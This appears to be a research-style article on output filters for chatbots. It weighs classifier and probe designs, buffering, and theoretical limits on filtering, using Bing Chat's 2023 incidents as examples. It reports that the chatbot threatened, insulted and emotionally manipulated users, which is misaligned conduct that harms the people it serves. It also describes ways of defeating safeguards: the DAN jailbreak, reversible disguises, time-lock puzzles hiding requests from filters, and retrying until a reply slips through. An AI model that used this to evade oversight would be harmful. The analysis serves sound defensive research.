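Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues cut this sharply by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flagged. In their final system, the cheap check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same arrangement for Google's models.

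Microsoft was short of computing capacity in February 2023 and would have found such savings valuable. But these designs came two or three years later, so they don't show what Microsoft could have installed at the time.

### The reply alone or the whole exchange

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for the user's message and another that read only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation before it. Their comparison of four systems gives the cost of each relative to the first:

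| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Compared with a classifier that read only replies, one that read the whole exchange roughly halved refusals and made the safeguards harder to defeat, although determined testers still found serious gaps in every version. The added context may not explain all of the improvement, because the classifier that read the whole exchange was also a larger model.

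Lenin and colleagues point out that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that the evidence of harm is usually in the reply itself. This is plausible for instructions and slurs, but much less so for Bing Chat's declarations of love to Roose, which were disturbing because of what he had already told it.

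A classifier that is given the user's message may still use it poorly, as the experiment with paired replies showed. It may also need more than the latest message. The classifier from Lenin's team reads only one message and the reply to it, so it would have missed anything Roose had said several turns earlier. The team lists scoring whole conversations as future work.

### Insults, threats and manipulation

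Most of this research concerns chatbots that give users dangerous help, whereas complaints about Bing Chat in February 2023 were often that it was hostile to users.

The two Anthropic papers test their classifiers only on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lenin and colleagues count an insulting reply as safe if it gives no harmful help. By that standard, their classifier would have been right to leave Bing Chat's insults to Thompson on the screen.

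Zhao and colleagues group insults, threats and harassment with discrimination, extremism and some misinformation in a broad category called "unethical acts", so they report no separate rate for threats.

Li and colleagues report separate scores for insults and emotional harm only in a side experiment. They used their classifier to help train another model to behave better, and GPT-4.1 rated that model's replies. The scores therefore measure the trained model's behavior, not how reliably the classifier detects insults.

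Emotional manipulation is even harder to label sentence by sentence. A procedure that looks for the first harmful word would find nothing to mark in "I'm in love with you." The accuracy figures are therefore little evidence that a current streaming classifier would have stopped the messages that upset Roose, though one that covers threats might well have caught the message to Lazar.

### Present practice

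Newer designs mostly try to avoid showing harmful text at all. Yu and colleagues keep the display one sentence behind the model, so that the classifier can check each sentence while the model writes the next. After the first sentence, the user should notice little delay. This is a form of buffered filtering, which Azure also uses by default. Lenin and colleagues show text immediately, but advise developers to hold back a short stretch of it where showing harmful text even briefly would be unacceptable.

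Zhao and colleagues also tested software that discards the flagged passage and has the model write it again. They held back 40 tokens and allowed up to five new attempts. A separate model graded the replies to a set of harmful requests, and the share it rated safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or about 3.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second, but they more often got a usable reply instead of a canned message like Bing Chat's.

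Anthropic's classifiers stop the stream when they flag it. For later versions, Cunningham and colleagues suggest letting the classifier's signals directly influence the words the model chooses, and training the classifier on data more like real traffic.

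## Arguments about what an output filter cannot do

Researchers can measure a filter's error rates only on harms that somebody has already defined and labelled. There are three arguments that an output filter would be inadequate however well it did on such tests. The writer Gwern Branwen made one of them about Bing in 2023. The other two come from computer science and concern filters in general, so it is not obvious how they apply to a chatbot that made its threats in plain English.

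### Harms nobody thought to label

Branwen was responding to Sarah Bird's account of how Microsoft had tested the chatbot. His argument has four premises:

1. Microsoft trained its classifiers on examples of harms it already knew about.
2. Users will provoke the chatbot in ways that nobody at Microsoft has thought of.
3. A classifier tends to pass harmful text that looks unlike its training examples.
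4. Deleting a reply does not change the model that wrote it.

He concluded that the filter would let the unforeseen harms through and that the model would go on producing them.

The first premise is partly a guess, because Bird described how Microsoft tested the product and not how it trained the filter, but it is true of most classifiers. Branwen supported the second with the example of DAN, a role-playing prompt that users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. He argued that a simulated attacker would almost certainly never think of it, but that once somebody had posted it on a forum, other people were sure to try it. He supported the third by noting that much of Sydney's strange behaviour, such as its emojis and repetitions, contained nothing obviously bad to flag.

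Branwen also believed that Microsoft had skipped *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. He inferred this, as Bird had not mentioned the method. Parakhin, the head of Bing, wrote in March of "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which Branwen read as a sign that the earlier ones had gone without it. Branwen also cited a press report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before release. All of this is also consistent with Microsoft having used RLHF from the start, but not enough. Branwen suggested from similar clues that the model might be a version of GPT-3, but Microsoft later said it was GPT-4.

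His argument about the filter does not depend on how Microsoft trained the model. Suppose a provocative question gets a harmful reply half the time, the filter deletes 90 percent of those replies, and attempts are independent. Each attempt then has a 5 percent chance of leaving a harmful reply on the screen, and a user who keeps asking will more likely than not get one within 14 attempts. If further training cut the model's rate of harmful replies from 50 to 5 percent, it would take about 139 attempts. Roose rephrased his request and soon got a second list much like the one the filter had deleted.

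Someone defending the filter can accept all four premises, because they are objections only to a filter that has to work alone. Microsoft also had the model's training, the metaprompt and, from 17 February, the cap on long chats. It could also have used the deleted replies as training data, and the filter would then have changed the model indirectly.

The layers help less if they fail on the same replies. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of harmful replies will together miss 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but 10 percent if they always miss the same ones. Checks designed by the same people from the same list of harms will probably share some weaknesses.

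Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe inside the model and a separate classifier made different enough mistakes to work better together than either did alone. In their study, testers trying to get weapons information out of Claude found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the classifier that read the whole exchange. At the older rate, they would have found only about four in the second set of attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

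Those testers were looking for unforeseen ways to obtain something that Anthropic had already put on its list. Their results are therefore a good reply to Branwen's point about DAN, but they don't show what happens when a harm isn't on the list. Microsoft, for example, may not have listed a chatbot's attempt to break up a marriage.

A more recent experiment supports Branwen's fourth premise, though weakly. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put increasingly thorough filters around unchanged models. The simplest filter drew several replies from the model, scored each for risk and chose a low-risk one. Drawing more replies reduced the share that were harmful, but the share levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. Dutt and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes harmful replies less likely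 but not impossible. However, they identified harmful replies by keywords, which can also flag harmless text about a dangerous subject, so some of the remaining replies they counted as harmful may not have been.

### Meanings that no filter can decide

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that filters have a more fundamental problem than incomplete training data. It studies what it calls *semantic censorship*, which means allowing or blocking text because of its meaning, as in a ban on helping with crimes. A ban on listed slurs is not semantic, because it depends only on which words appear.

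Their first result concerns replies that contain computer programs. It uses Rice's theorem, published in 1953, according to which no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Roughly, the argument is that a perfect filter could tell whether any program will ever do something forbidden. Someone could then write a program that runs an arbitrary program A in isolation and does the forbidden thing as soon as A finishes. Checking the new program with the filter would show whether A ever finishes, but Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

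The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real computers. They therefore give a second argument that works for replies of limited length:

1. If a text is forbidden, a disguised version is also forbidden when the reader knows how to undo the disguise.
2. The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the reply and does not know which disguises the user can undo.

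For any permitted sentence and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden sentence into the permitted one. For example, if two people have agreed that a remark about the weather means "go ahead", nobody else can discover this by studying the remark. Any permitted sentence might be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to block it. A filter that follows its own rule consistently must therefore block everything or allow everything.

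The result is valid but depends heavily on the third premise. Glukhov and colleagues write that the result does not apply to a filter that also reads the user's message, where the user may have had to describe the disguise. They argue that such a filter would still face the problem with programs. It could also miss a user who asks for harmless parts in separate chats and then assembles them. They did not study filters that examine the model's internal workings.

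The second premise was doubtful in 2023, when models often failed to follow complicated instructions correctly. Models have since become much more capable, but disguising content still lowers their performance. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of hiding harmful content on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The gap between the two lower scores worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces performance less.

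The premise that matters most for an ordinary chat is the first, that the user wants the forbidden text and can decode it, as someone seeking instructions for a weapon might. Lazar was in the opposite position, since Bing Chat was threatening him. He would not have felt threatened by a message disguised so well that he could not read it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a filter must miss threats, insults or declarations of love that an unsuspecting user can read.

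A worst-case theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter is wrong. The theorem holds whether the filter misjudges one reply in a billion or one in two. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit when it checks programs, and it is still useful.

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a related proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof adapts the reasoning Kurt Gödel used to show that consistent systems of mathematical axioms leave some truths unprovable. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when one fails, so that finding the next weakness takes more resources than attackers have. Branwen had mocked Parakhin's team for treating each trick as a loophole to patch. Vassilev agrees that patching never ends but considers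 it worthwhile.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The third argument uses cryptography to show that a cheap filter cannot guarantee the safety of an expensive model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use "intelligence" for a model's ability to work out answers and "judgment" for the decision about which answers are safe to release. They argue that a company cannot leave the intelligence to a model and the judgment to an external filter. Their main theorem is about *prompt filters*, which check the user's message before the model receives it:

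1. A useful filter has to be much faster than the model. Otherwise the company could use the filter in place of the model, and an equally powerful filter would need a guard of its own.
2. Some puzzles take a set amount of time to solve and look like random noise to anyone with much less time.
3. Someone can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, and the puzzle in an ordinary-looking message.
4. The model has time to solve the puzzle, and the filter does not.

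It follows that there are models that no much faster prompt filter can protect.

The puzzles in the second premise are called *time-lock puzzles*. In the best-known version, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver starts with *r* and squares *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, to get *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so cryptographers believe that extra computers do not help. The maker, who knows *p* and *q*, can get the result faster by first replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

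For example, suppose *p* = 7, *q* = 11 and *n* = 77, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a much larger *t*, the solver may need hours to find an answer that the maker can calculate almost immediately.

The third premise, the most surprising, concerns the random numbers a language model uses to choose among possible next words. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing words that lets someone with the right software recover those numbers from the finished text. If a puzzle that looks random replaces the numbers, the text still looks like any other text from the same source, so a filter that blocked it would have to block innocent messages too. Once the text passes the filter, the model recovers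 the numbers, solves the puzzle and follows the request inside.

No ordinary chatbot does this. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does, because they needed only to prove that such models can exist. In *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on a lecture by Gluch at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem does not show that a given deployed model is already open to attack. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the result more broadly, as true of any filter-based system.

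This theorem also does not apply directly to Bing's output filter, because the puzzle hides only the request. The model answers in plain text, so a filter on replies could still catch the answer. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters. Unlike the first, it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it applies only where the filter cannot readily tell whether a reply is harmful. In the proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle in the reply, and only something with much more time than the filter, such as the outside world, can uncover it. Their more realistic example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

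They write that output filters are "trivial to construct" where harm is easy to recognise. This is too optimistic about real classifiers, which make mistakes on plain text too, but it does mean that the theorem doesn't cover a threat like the one made to Lazar.

| Type of filter | Do the theorems rule out a guarantee? |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Yes, if time-lock puzzles exist |
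| Slower prompt filter | Only if the user shares a secret key with the model or the model has a public key |
| Output filter, where harm is hard to recognise | Yes, if time-lock puzzles exist, even when the filter is more powerful than the model |
| Output filter, where harm is easy to recognise | No |
| Filter that can examine the model's internal workings | No |

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, added an experiment with two small filters, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Of 1,097 known prompts for getting around safeguards, Llama Guard let 34 percent through and ShieldGemma 79 percent. None of these prompts contained a puzzle or code, so the failures are ordinary classifier errors, not examples of the theorem. The filters also passed between 59 and 90 percent of the resulting replies, but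 these figures include any harmless replies.

The later version concludes that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That does not follow from the theorems, which only rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model. A company may reasonably accept a small risk with the model it runs.

The probes that Cunningham and colleagues describe are a promising practical reply, because they belong to the last row of the table and can use the model's computation without repeating it. If a model had decoded a hidden request, some trace of the decoded request would probably appear in the numbers that the probe reads. This is not a proof, and somebody could presumably train a model to hide the trace, but it shows that a check that takes little compute need not be external to the model.

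### What only retraction gets wrong

All three arguments would apply equally to a filter that checked every reply before showing it. Bing's filter had a further problem. Because it checked text after displaying it, the reader might already have seen a reply by the time it was deleted, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

Buffering can keep users from seeing an offending passage before it is deleted. If the classifier flags the passage *d* characters after it starts, and the server keeps the display *b* characters behind the model, the user sees *d* − *b* characters of it, or none if *b* is at least as large as *d*. For example, if *d* is 600, a user without a buffer sees about 100 words before the deletion. A buffer of 400 characters reduces that to about 33 words, and a buffer of 600 reduces it to zero.

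At the streaming speed assumed earlier, a 600-character buffer delays the first words by 7.5 seconds. If the model were five times as fast and the classifier kept up, the delay would be 1.5 seconds. Buffering has therefore become easier to justify as models have become faster.

A better classifier reduces *d*, but if the server displays text before checking it, the user will still see at least a few words of a harmful reply unless the classifier predicts the harm before it appears. Training the model to write fewer harmful replies makes retractions rarer but doesn't help users who read the remaining ones.

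Users who see a reply deleted also learn that there was something to hide. Roose and Thompson both asked the chatbot for the deleted text, and Thompson started recording his screen. A filter that blocks a reply before any of it appears gives users less to be curious about.

| Limit | Buffering | Better classifier | Changing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reader has already seen the text | Removes the problem if the buffer is long enough | Shortens the exposure | Makes it rarer |
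| Nobody foresaw this kind of harm | No effect | Helps once somebody has identified the harm | May help, but training has blind spots too |
| The model tends to write harmful text | No effect | No effect | Reduces the tendency |
| The harm depends on earlier messages | No effect | Helps if the classifier reads them | May help |
| A willing user has disguised the meaning | No effect | Helps if the classifier reads the request, without a guarantee | May help, without a guarantee |

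A long enough buffer would have kept Roose from seeing the reply about a deadly virus, but it would only have delayed the declarations of love by a few seconds. To prevent those, Microsoft needed a classifier that considered the whole conversation, or a model less likely to write them. Further training would not have fully solved the problem either. As Branwen himself noted, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, and users still found ways around its rules.
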